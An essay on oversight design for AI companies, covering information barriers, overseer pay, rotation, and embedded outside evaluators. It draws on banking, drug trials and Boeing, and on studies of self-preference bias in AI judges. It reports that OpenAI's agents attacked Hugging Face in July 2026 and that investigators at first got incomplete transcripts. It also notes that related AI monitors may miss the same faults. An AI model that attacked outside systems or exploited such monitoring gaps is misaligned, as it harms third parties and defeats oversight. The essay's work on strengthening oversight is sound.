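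Keeping test questions secret does not justify keeping the conclusions secret. In April 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through assurance evaluations before its release, but the company had not yet published the model's safety report, so the public had to take Google's word for the results.

### Keeping early results secret

Medical researchers put a firewall around results as well as questions. In a blinded trial of a new drug, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who the comparison treatment. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, shouldn't see how the two groups compare until the end. But somebody has to notice if the drug is killing people, so many large trials have a committee of outside doctors and statisticians monitor the results.

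At set points in the trial, a statistician independent of the sponsor's team prepares the results for each group. The committee may first meet the sponsor to discuss topics like recruitment and missing data. It then compares the groups' results in private and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. If it recommends continuing, the sponsor is told so but doesn't see the figures. A sponsor that saw a disappointing early result might be tempted to change what the trial measures, and doctors who heard that the drug was doing better might stop enrolling patients who could be assigned the other treatment.

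An AI company has less reason than a drug company to withhold early results from its developers, because developers can fix a model while they are building it, whereas a drug company can't reformulate a drug halfway through a trial. If overseers discover in March that a model is good at planning cyberattacks but don't tell the developers until June, the developers lose three months they could have spent working on the problem.

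The overseers' unfinished verdicts are more worth hiding. If developers learn that two of the five reviewers are leaning towards refusal, they know whom to lobby. The company can keep each reviewer's opinion secret until all five have written theirs down, while still passing on facts about the model immediately. A reviewer who thinks the danger is urgent should be free to tell whoever can stop the work before then. The rule leaves developers unsure for a few days whether to prepare for a launch. It has failed if a developer rebuts an argument that exists only in a reviewer's draft.

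### Keeping people from reviewing their own work

Nobody should review a model, safeguard or test they helped build. Team names don't reliably show who the builders were. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes the model as developed "in partnership with internal safety, security, and responsibility teams", so a member of a safety team might be a builder, a reviewer or both. It is safer to list everyone who worked on the training data, safeguards and tests, and compare those names with the list of reviewers.

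The company also has to decide how long the ban lasts. A developer who joined the oversight team last month would be reviewing her own work. After two years the models she built may be out of use, but she may still favor a training method she invented. A ban of a year or two on reviewing her former team, and a permanent one on reviewing her own inventions, would address both problems.

When only the inventor of a safeguard understands it, she can explain it, answer questions and even rerun the tests, while someone else decides what the results mean and signs the review. The bank regulators' 2011 guidance allowed a similar arrangement. A small company might have two product teams review each other's models, but each team would have a reason to be lenient because it would soon need the other's approval.

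This barrier reduces the number of experts who can review a model. If 12 employees understand a training method well and 9 of them worked on the model, the other 3 have to do all the reviewing. When one is on holiday and another is busy, either the launch waits or somebody asks for an exception. Frequent exceptions are therefore a warning sign. If half of all reviews need an exception, the company has too few independent experts and should hire more.

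### Keeping launches out of the overseers' pay

An overseer's bonus, shares and targets shouldn't reward her for a launch. American investment banks have long shown what can happen when they do, and how regulators tried to stop it.

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, banks employed both analysts who advised investors on which shares to buy and bankers who sold services to the companies that issued those shares. Some analysts published flattering research to help the bankers win business. Twelve banks agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement in 2003 and 2004 (Stempel, 2025, *Two investment banks seek freedom from US SEC analyst research settlement*). Its terms included hard information barriers, funding for independent research and standard disclosures (Freshfields, 2025, *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement*).

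The settlement still let analysts and bankers talk, but only with a compliance officer present as a chaperone. For example, a banker could ask an analyst how she saw the airline industry, but the chaperone could stop the conversation if the banker hinted that one airline deserved a better rating. The banks tried to end all such restrictions in 2010, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted only some of the changes, according to Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley. In 2025 two firms told a judge that the remaining rules were "onerous".

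The settlement's special restrictions no longer bind the banks. On December 5, 2025, the SEC agreed to end them, partly because a newer regulation, Rule 2241, dealt with the same conflicts (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The court has since approved the change, according to *Time to Move On* by Cook, who runs the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA wrote Rule 2241 and applies it to the remaining settlement banks and more than 250 other firms. Under the rule, bankers can't read draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and firms can't pay analysts for helping to win banking business. Firms must still maintain information barriers, but they can choose when to use a chaperone.

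Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected that the industry still needed the settlement, especially its requirement to chaperone every conversation. Cook replied with a 2014 case in which analysts improperly solicited business from a company planning to sell shares to the public. Some worked for banks under the settlement and at least one did not, so the settlement hadn't prevented the misconduct. But Cook is defending his own organisation's rules, and one case can't show how many other breaches the chaperones prevented. Also, because analysts solicit business by talking to the client, a chaperone who sits in on their talks with bankers may never hear about it.

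For an AI company, the rule about pay is the better one to copy first. It doesn't stop anyone from talking, and American regulators kept it when they made chaperones optional. A chaperone could still be useful when a product manager wants to discuss an unfinished verdict with a reviewer, but it would be unreasonable to require one whenever an overseer has a question about a log file.

Shares are harder to deal with than bonuses, because a successful launch can raise their value. The company could pay an overseer entirely in cash, or give her shares that she can't sell for five years, so that a disaster in the meantime would cost her money. But delayed shares do little to make her care about harm that never affects the share price. A developer who becomes an overseer may already own a large stake. She could disclose it, sell it on a fixed schedule, and stay out of the biggest launch decisions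 until she has finished selling.

If the company does well, overseers paid in cash will earn less than the developers they review, so the company will have to offer them higher salaries or accept weaker candidates. It should also check their annual targets, because a target like "Help the team ship on time" is effectively a launch bonus if anyone's pay depends on it.

### When AI reviews work that AI wrote

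An AI model that reviews safety-test code written by another model may be biased, even though neither has a bonus or a career to protect. Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output, and family preference is its tendency to favour the output of related models, such as a smaller version from the same company.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. The researchers measured self-preference as the average rank the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the self-preference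 was one position.

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 positions on average. The largest possible shift was seven. The results for four of the models show why the choice of measure matters:

| Model as judge | Bias in rank | Bias in score (0–5 scale) | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
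| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |

Counting only wins is misleading because it makes Opus look the most biased and Qwen look fair. The other models also ranked Opus's answers best, and they ranked Qwen's answers even lower than Qwen did. Terra scored its own answers lower than the other models did, but still ranked them above almost all the others. The doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the study can't show which rankings were most accurate.

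Hiding the author's name, the most obvious firewall, achieved almost nothing here. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. The models were probably responding to something in the text, such as its style. Removing the list of grading criteria didn't help either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), self-preference also persisted under detailed criteria, and it was stronger when a model recognised the output as its own, especially in a coding test.

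In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had selected from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognise. Here, self-preference disappeared when the models judged blind. But they gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. Hiding authorship is therefore a sensible precaution, though it can't remove the bias that comes from style.

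These results concern models judging their own work, which a company could avoid by having a different model from the same family do the judging. Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.27 positions towards a family's two answers, but one of those was always the judge's own. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) separated family bias from self-bias by having no model judge its own answers. They used four older model families with public weights: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. For each family, they compared how much support its answers got from a related judge and from the other three judges.

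Judges gave answers from related models between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. For example, Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for people's opinions of the same answers, so better quality probably doesn't explain it. Familiarity may be part of the reason, because the judges could predict text from related models more easily. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, which is a good reason not to rely on a single verdict from any of these judges.

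Other evidence on whether judges favour models from their own family is mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, by 3.80 and 2.63 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher than the other judges on the model from its own family. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, the comparisons between models stayed much the same whichever model graded them. This is reassuring because grading safety tests is closer to an overseer's work than ranking medical advice is. But all the graders could be too lenient and still put the models in the same order.

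In part of its safety testing for Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind used prompted Gemini models to attack the target model and other Gemini models to judge its answers. The company could produce thousands of test examples an hour this way, and it found problems it hadn't known about. This is a good use of related models, because each fault they find is useful even if they miss others. It is much riskier to treat the absence of faults as proof that a model is safe.

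Related models may overlook the same mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a model leaves a serious fault in 5% of the programs it writes. An unrelated reviewer that misses 20% of these faults would leave serious faults in 1% of all the programs. A related reviewer might be just as skilled in general but miss 60% of these faults, because whatever led the first model to make them also stops the second from noticing them. It would leave serious faults in 3% of the programs. The studies above measured which answers models prefer, not which faults they miss. Until someone measures the overlap for the models in question, a company shouldn't count a reviewer from the same family as separate.

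A model from another family is a better reviewer, but a company may not want to send secret code to a competitor. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, though that model may be less capable and so miss faults. Whichever model it uses, the company should hide the author's identity from the model and, when comparing two pieces of work, present them in both orders. A person who built neither the code nor the reviewing model should then check some of the programs in which the reviewer found no faults before deciding whether to approve the work.

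## Arranging regular contact with the developers

After a company decides what its overseers and developers should keep from each other, it still has to arrange for them to talk. If it leaves this to chance, the overseers will hear most from the developers who like them. The two groups can meet at release gates, or risk staff can work in the development teams. The company can also post resident inspectors, who watch the work without joining it, or hold working sessions in which both groups look for dangers together.

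How much contact a project needs depends partly on how quickly its risks change. Kaplan and Mikes (2012), in *Managing Risks*, studied how companies handle risks they take deliberately in the hope of a return. They argue that strict rules work well against bribery or rogue trading, because a company gains nothing by tolerating them. Deliberate risks need open debate, because people are overconfident about their own plans and tend to keep their doubts to themselves once a group has decided.

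When risks change slowly, as in building spacecraft, independent experts can review a project once or twice a year. In a stable company whose risks are spread across many departments, a small central team can collect them in workshops. A bank whose position can change with a single deal needs experts who work alongside the people making the deals.

At an AI company, a training run can give a model a new ability within weeks, which is a reason to have an overseer working alongside the developers. The decision to release the model, however, comes at a fixed point and suits a formal review. Kaplan and Mikes rely on company examples and don't measure whether any approach reduced losses, so their scheme is more useful for choosing a form of contact than for predicting how well it will work.

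The table suggests how to run each form. The lengths of service are judgements, because none of the studies below establishes an ideal one.

| Form of contact | Who attends | What developers disclose | What goes on record | Who decides | When staff rotate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review at a release gate | The review board and the developers who ran the tests | Every result, including abandoned tests, and all changes since the last review | Each reviewer's verdict, the conditions of release and any dissent | The board or the head of risk | A third of the board each year |
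| Risk staff in a development team | One or two analysts, at all the team's ordinary meetings | Plans, logs and failed experiments, as they arise | A weekly note straight to the head of risk | The analyst can pause a step; the head of risk settles it | After each major model, or after two years |
| Resident inspector | The inspector and anyone she wants to question | Whatever she asks for, without notice | Her requests, the answers and any refusals | She reports; the head of risk decides | Every two years, with an overlap |
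| Shared working session | Developers, overseers, security and product staff | Known weaknesses and private worries | Votes, planned actions and an owner for each risk | Nobody approves a launch there | A new facilitator every few sessions |

### Reviews at release gates

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory has a risk review board of independent technical experts who challenge its engineers' designs and their plans for handling failures. The meetings are deliberately confrontational, and one board member told Kaplan and Mikes that people tear each other apart. The head of the board also meets the project leader every quarter, so objections don't have to wait for the next full meeting.

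Besides criticising, the board decides how much spare money and time each part of a project must set aside. A simple extension of an earlier mission needs a financial reserve of 10% to 20%, while a component that has never worked even on Earth may need 50% to 75%. JPL has postponed or cancelled projects that couldn't afford the recommended reserve.

An AI company could apply the same idea to testing time. If a minor update needs ten working days of tests, the overseers might add one or two spare days. If a model can operate a computer by itself for the first time, they might add five to seven, because the tests are more likely to turn up something unexpected. The launch schedule would include those days from the start, so an overseer who found a fault wouldn't immediately have to ask for a delay.

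Developers should send their results to the board at least a week before the meeting. The engineers who ran the tests should attend with their manager, because the manager may not know why one result looks odd. If the board approves a release on conditions, the minutes should record who is responsible for each condition and the deadline for meeting it.

The best measurements of what a review with real power can achieve come from mortgage lending. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015) analysed 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank and found that review by risk managers cut defaults by more than half. The bank's loan officers had an incentive to lend as much as possible, while its risk managers received a fixed salary and had the final say on risky applications.

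A computer rated each applicant. That rating and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home determined whether a risk manager had to approve the loan. Applicants just above and just below a cutoff were much alike, so the review probably caused any sudden difference in their default rates. At one cutoff in Berg's 2014 working paper, 4.36% of the borrowers who narrowly avoided review defaulted within two years, and review lowered that rate by about 2.8 percentage points. In May 2009, the bank extended its reviews to more kinds of loan, and the odds of default on those loans fell by almost 60% compared with loans whose treatment had not changed.

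Reviewed loans defaulted slightly more often than the others, at 3.18% against 2.81%, because the bank sent its riskiest applications to the risk managers. A simple comparison would therefore have made the reviews look useless. An AI company could make the same mistake by comparing reviewed launches with unreviewed ones.

The risk managers worked in a single city and never spoke to the borrowers. They dealt with loan officers by phone and email and usually decided within a day or two. Each loan officer had the same risk manager every time, so the manager could learn how far to trust that officer's impressions of borrowers. The contact was fairly distant, but it was regular and quick, and it didn't require the two to like each other.

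Berg found the same benefit whether or not the loan officer was experienced, which suggests that the risk managers' main advantage wasn't greater skill. In a 2014 talk, Berg compared them to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who argued against making someone a saint. The advocate didn't know more than the other side but had different incentives, and his presence was enough to make the others behave properly.

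The study supports separate incentives more clearly than contact. The bank didn't try reviews without phone calls, so Berg couldn't measure what the calls added. A risk manager can also learn a lot about a mortgage from a payslip and a valuation, whereas an overseer may need months to understand a new AI model.

Some loan officers changed the figures in an application to avoid a review. Berg could detect this because the bank's computers had kept the original entries. When he accounted for these changes, one estimate of the benefit fell from 3.3 percentage points to 2.9. An AI company should likewise keep the first description developers submit for any change. If "adds web browsing" becomes "minor update" a day later, an overseer should ask why.

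The bank's risk managers had also implicitly committed to accepting a certain share of applications, and they approved about 80%. Such a commitment is a reasonable way to restrain an overcautious reviewer when there are thousands of similar loans. An AI company with five launches a year shouldn't copy it, because after one refusal the board would feel obliged to approve the next four.

### Risk staff in development teams

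JP Morgan Private Bank began placing risk managers beside its portfolio managers in 2007. Kaplan and Mikes describe how the risk managers kept asking "what if" questions and checked how proposed trades would affect a whole portfolio in a crisis. One risk manager, Gregoriy Zhikarev, explained that a portfolio manager might bring him three trades that all added to the same kind of risk. Nine times out of ten, he said, the portfolio manager hadn't wanted that, and they redesigned the trades together.

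An analyst on an AI development team could do the same. Suppose one engineer wants to give a model internet access, another wants to let it run overnight, and a third wants it to edit the company's code. Each request looks reasonable, but together they would let the model work unsupervised for hours with a way to send data out. A release board would hear about this much later, but the analyst can point it out the same afternoon, and the engineers can change the plan before anyone has spent a week on it.

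Kaplan and Mikes see the main danger as embedded staff who "go native" and begin to make deals when they should be questioning them. They rely on the senior risk officer, and ultimately the chief executive, to prevent this. That safeguard is rather weak at an AI company whose chief executive also wants the launch. The risk managers at the private bank reported both to the business and to an independent risk department, but dual reporting helps only if the risk department has more say over their careers. The head of an AI development team can reasonably decide where an analyst sits and which meetings she attends, but not how her work is appraised.

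JP Morgan as a whole may not be a model of good risk management. Harvard Business Review's editors later added a note to *Managing Risks* explaining that the bank had revealed large trading losses at one of its units after the article went to press. The losses show that one can infer little about a large company from a successful arrangement in part of it, though they don't show that the private bank's risk managers failed.

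The analyst needs standing access to the team's plans, logs and message channels, so she doesn't have to ask for each document. If the developers set up a new channel without her, she should find out what they use it for. Every week she writes a short note to the head of risk, which the developers can comment on but not edit. She may suggest a safeguard to the developers, but someone else should then judge whether it works.

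She also needs limited power to act. She might be able to pause a risky step for a day while the head of risk reviews it, but not approve a launch. Developers who disagreed with her could quickly get another opinion, and she would not have to win every argument with people she sees regularly.

An analyst with few formal powers depends heavily on people listening to her. *How do risk managers become influential?* (Hall, Mikes and Millo, 2015) reports a five-year study of risk managers at two British banks, who were competing with other experts for busy people's attention. The managers gained influence partly through personal connections with decision makers and partly through "toolmaking", the paper's term for adopting, using and reworking tools for analysing risk.

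Building useful tools may be a safer way for an analyst to gain influence than making friends, because an analyst who relies on friendship can lose her influence by objecting to a launch. She could build a chart showing how each new version of a model performs on tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would consult it because it saved them work, even if they didn't like her. But the chart should use different questions from the held-out tests that decide a release. Hall and colleagues studied how risk managers at banks became influential, but their study doesn't establish that the banks became safer as a result.

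### Resident inspectors

A resident inspector has a desk near the developers but doesn't help them plan or build anything. She reads the logs, attends whichever meetings she likes, questions people and reports to the head of risk. She learns much of what an embedded analyst would, and has less reason to want the project to succeed. However, developers may treat her as a spy, whereas they might bring a problem to an analyst who has helped them before.

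Several studies of American bank supervisors have measured the effect of working near the banks they oversee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has more than 60 field offices. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that when banks' local office closed and a more distant one took over, they paid out cash, borrowed more, lent more and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area.

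The researchers traced the offices through internal telephone directories from 1984 to 2014. In a summary of an earlier draft, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they estimated that capital as a share of assets fell by an extra 3.7% at the affected banks. For a bank with capital worth 8% of its assets, that would mean a fall to about 7.7%. Dividends at the affected banks rose by 10% more than at unaffected banks, and more of them failed two to three years later.

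The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger one nearby was losing business, not because of problems at the small office's own banks. This makes it less likely that troubled banks caused the closures and made the comparison misleading. In their 2017 slides, Gopalan and colleagues also found that banks became more cautious when an office opened nearby, and that closures had no effect on local state-chartered banks, which the OCC doesn't supervise. A less strict comparison gave a smaller fall in capital, of 2.3%.

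OCC headquarters could already see these capital figures in the banks' regular reports, so missing figures can't explain why the closures mattered. Supervisors a short drive away could notice things that don't appear in accounts, and the closures had a stronger effect when they lengthened the drive. An AI company should therefore be careful about assuming that access to logs and dashboards can fully replace a person on site.

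Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2024), in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, found much the same across three federal regulators between 2002 and 2013. Banks whose local regulatory office closed increased their lending by 6% to 10%, especially in riskier areas such as commercial property. Those whose office closed before the 2008 financial crisis had more bad loans during it and were more likely to fail.

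Lim and colleagues found that banks became less safe on average after these closures. The opposite would be expected if nearby supervisors had mostly been too friendly with bankers, which is the argument for separation. The researchers accept, though, that being nearby can make supervisors both friendlier and better informed. They also found that banks earned less for the risks they took after an office closed, perhaps because they had lost a source of useful advice.

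A reform in China had similar results. In *Local Bank Supervision*, Gong, Lambert and Wagner studied bank branches whose supervision moved from the national to the city level. Those branches became 50% to 74% more likely to face an enforcement action, even though one might have expected city officials to go easy on banks that lend to local businesses. Banks under tighter local supervision also lent more conservatively.

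This evidence supports contact, but it doesn't support leaving an inspector in the same building for years. Lim and colleagues chose small community banks because examiners travel to them instead of working inside them, so they compared supervisors who visit from nearby with supervisors who visit from further away. Both groups work for the government and have legal powers over the bank, which gives them much more independence than a company's own inspector.

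In a 2013 report that Lim and colleagues quote, the OCC acknowledged that some staff stayed with the same bank for many years and that examiners "may get stale". They could also become too familiar with the bank's middle managers, which would at least look like capture.

### Shared working sessions

Some risks fall outside everyone's job. At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, the chief risk officer ran dozens of workshops a year in which employees from every level ranked the main risks to the company's goals. They voted anonymously to score each risk from 1 to 5 for its impact, its likelihood and the strength of existing controls. They also discussed the scores, recommended actions and gave each major risk an owner.

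An AI company could hold a session like this before a big training run and another before giving a model new tools. The participants should include people who rarely attend safety reviews, such as the engineers who manage passwords. Developers can describe weaknesses they suspect but haven't tested, and overseers can describe attacks they have seen elsewhere.

Anonymous votes help junior staff, who might not want to contradict their manager, but an average can hide the most useful answer. If nine people give a risk 2 out of 5 and one gives it 5, the average is 2.3. The person who voted 5 may have misunderstood the question, or may be the only one who knows about a fault. The facilitator can ask the whole group for the best case for a 5, so nobody has to admit to the vote. In a team of four, people may guess who voted 5 anyway, so the facilitator should collect views privately beforehand.

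Developers also need a reason to be candid. Hydro One linked its budget to the risks it had identified, and its managers had to defend their investment plans to colleagues and senior executives. Kaplan and Mikes report that managers learned to stop hiding risks because they wanted money for projects that would reduce them. An AI company could set aside computing power and engineers to fix problems that developers disclose.

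Regular sessions with developers work best when nobody has to approve or refuse anything. Developers can then think aloud without worrying that a stray remark will decide whether the model launches, although overseers remain free to investigate what they hear. The notes should state each risk and its owner, but not who first mentioned it. If the owner hasn't dealt with a risk by the next release gate, the board should see the notes.

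The sessions also bring together specialists who would otherwise work separately. Kaplan and Mikes warn that banks often manage different kinds of risk in separate groups, which makes it hard to discuss how the risks interact. OpenAI risked a similar problem when it divided up its preparedness work.

### When to rotate overseers

An overseer who stays with the same developers for years may start to go easy on them or keep checking the same things. Research on factory inspections gives some idea of how much this matters. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers to global companies. Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations, an average of 6.2 instead of 6.5, when one of their members had audited the same factory before.

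The researchers controlled for how many times each factory had already been audited, since factories may improve between audits. The auditing firm also said that it chose auditors by language and availability, which makes it less likely that returning auditors went to better factories. But nobody knows the true number of violations, and the study can't distinguish the effects of friendliness from those of habit. If habit is the problem, a company could keep the same auditor and give her a different checklist.

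Familiarity had a smaller effect than who paid for the audit. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the company buying the goods did. An AI company should therefore settle how its overseers are paid before deciding how often to move them.

Audit teams also found more violations when they were better trained, with 0.14 more for each extra course their best-trained member had taken. If replacing a returning auditor leaves the team's best-trained member with two fewer courses, the team would find 0.28 fewer violations because of the lost training and only 0.3 more because of the newcomer, so the rotation would hardly be worthwhile. Short and colleagues still advise companies to insist on regular rotation, along with better-trained auditors.

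Another argument for rotation is that overseers may not want to expose their own past mistakes. Berg cites research by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), which found that loan officers who monitored the same borrower for several years were reluctant to report bad news because it reflected badly on their earlier judgement. An overseer who approved the last version of a model has the same reason to play down a fault that was already in it, while her successor might be glad to find one.

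The bank in Berg's study kept each loan officer with the same risk manager, and its reviews worked very well. Berg didn't compare permanent pairs with changing ones, so this result is consistent with the factory study. The bank might have done slightly better with rotation, or the time saved by knowing each other may have outweighed what the bank lost by not rotating. Several auditing managers told Short and colleagues that sending the same person back made an audit quicker and cheaper.

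Replacing too many overseers at once can do more harm than letting them become familiar with the developers. Lim and colleagues describe a study by Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) of a regional supervisor that moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its examiners quit, and the savings institutions they had supervised became riskier. An AI company with four embedded analysts on two-year terms could replace one every six months, so each newcomer would join three colleagues who had served 6, 12 and 18 months. If the company replaced all four together, none of the new analysts would know the project.

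The best time to replace an analyst is between two models, since an analyst who leaves halfway through a training run takes a lot of unwritten knowledge with her. She and her successor should overlap for a few weeks. In that time, the successor should retest something the departing analyst passed, before reading her notes on it. The company should also tell the departing analyst where she will work next. If she hopes for a job on the development team, a rule meant to keep her independent could make her more eager to please the developers.

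### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how close contact can fail when overseers lack independence. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve new aircraft, but it has long delegated some of the checks to the manufacturers' employees. Regulators in other countries do this too, because the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft best and regulators have limited staff. At Boeing, these employees were checking their own employer's aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

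The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After an 18-month investigation, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had impaired its FAA representatives' ability to act independently.

The representatives were close enough to the work to notice important problems. The committee found that in several cases they knew of safety information but didn't pass it to the FAA, because no rule required them to. According to Business Jet Traveler's account of the report, in some instances a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, but those concerns did not lead to adequate design changes. More contact with the engineers would not have helped, because the people acting for the regulator already had the information.

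Boeing and the FAA had long known about the conflict of interest. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing agreed that the two most senior people in the programme would not advocate for the company. That November, 39% of the representatives said in an internal Boeing survey that they had experienced "undue pressure", so the rule evidently didn't protect everyone below those two. Claims Journal (2020) reported that in June 2019 and March 2020 the FAA was still writing to Boeing about possible undue pressure.

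One person can also end up with two incompatible jobs. A Senate Commerce Committee document describes a Mr Kucera, who had to test engines for the FAA and also prepare the same engines to pass. He thought nobody should do both. An AI safety team that certifies its own safeguards is in the same position.

The FAA's own staff were not fully independent either. The committee found that senior managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, including over the 737 MAX's rudder cables. In a survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56% believed that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. A Boeing representative who did go to the FAA therefore couldn't be sure the FAA's managers would support her.

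The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing and the FAA suggested that the approval had complied with the rules. The 39% figure measures how employees felt and doesn't show how many findings they changed. The committee claimed only that fuller disclosure might have prevented the crashes. But even if it would not have, the FAA was relying on people who could see a problem and report it to their employer without telling the FAA, and break no rule.

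A risk analyst in an AI development team could easily end up in the same position. The company could require her to tell the head of risk about any safety concern on the same day she raises it with the developers. Then she would not have to decide, under pressure from her colleagues, whether a problem was serious enough to go over their heads.

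## Bringing outside evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company, with access to its staff and internal systems. She can watch the work as closely as a resident inspector can. Unlike Boeing's representatives, she depends on another organisation for her pay and promotion, but she still needs the company to give her a login and a desk, and to invite her back.

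Before an outside evaluator starts work, she and the company have to agree on what she will examine, what she can see and whom she can question. They also have to agree on who pays her, what other business her employer does with the company, what the company may cut from her report, who decides whether to publish it, and whether she may work for a rival. One bad term can undermine the rest. For example, if she can read every file but needs the company's permission to publish, the public learns only what the company is willing to disclose.

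Outsiders have mostly tested finished models. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research warns that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outsiders the fairly modest job of confirming its safety claims or adding evidence for them.

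Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do without human help, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. But it was reviewing an argument that Anthropic had written, while an evaluator embedded in the company can look for problems that the company didn't think to write about.

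### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two people from METR and one from Redwood investigate. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts, the records of what the agents wrote and did, only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

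If the evaluators had kept to the original plan, they would have based their report on worse records. The gaps in those records may have been innocent, since a company in an emergency can lose track of its own logs, but an evaluator can't easily tell innocent gaps from deliberate ones. She can protect herself by asking for a list of every run before she asks for the transcripts. If the list has 1,000 runs and only 870 transcripts arrive, she knows 130 are missing. The list should come straight from the system that records the runs, because the team under investigation might leave the same runs out of both the list and the transcripts.

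Complete records are of little use without time to read them. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days, at two minutes per transcript, would get through 4,320. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues treat this as a general problem in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, because agents produce more records than evaluators can inspect and the tools for reading them need evaluation too. A contract that offers access to ten more systems but no more days may therefore add very little.

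OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

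The worry they admitted to is reasonable even for someone who cares only about the public. Suppose AI companies will have five more serious incidents in the next few years, and would let outsiders investigate four of them after a gentle report but only two after a blunt one. An evaluator with no shares, no fee and no wish to work in the industry would still have a reason to be gentle, because two extra investigations might be worth more than one blunt paragraph. Rules about conflicts of interest can't remove that reason. A company could weaken it by promising to admit outsiders after every incident above a certain severity for the next three years, so that evaluators would not lose access to the second incident by writing a harsh report on the first.

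### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. The evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could publish key findings "without editorial control". The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. The company said soon afterwards that assessors should have "editorial independence".

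Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluation organisations, responded with its own conditions in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 18, 2026). More than 200 researchers eventually signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asks companies to use evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with the companies they assess, and that accept no reward tied to their findings. It also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and the nature of their access, and it calls for protection from retaliation.

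One of its less obvious conditions is that a company should embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. This would help a reader who can't inspect the model. If three evaluators agree that a safeguard works and a fourth disagrees, she at least knows which argument to look at more closely.

The Forum already had a standard and checklist for outside evaluations, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to December 4, 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs the Forum. It also became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so the people who write the rules for evaluators are partly writing them for themselves. In their defence, nobody else had produced a common standard for them to follow.

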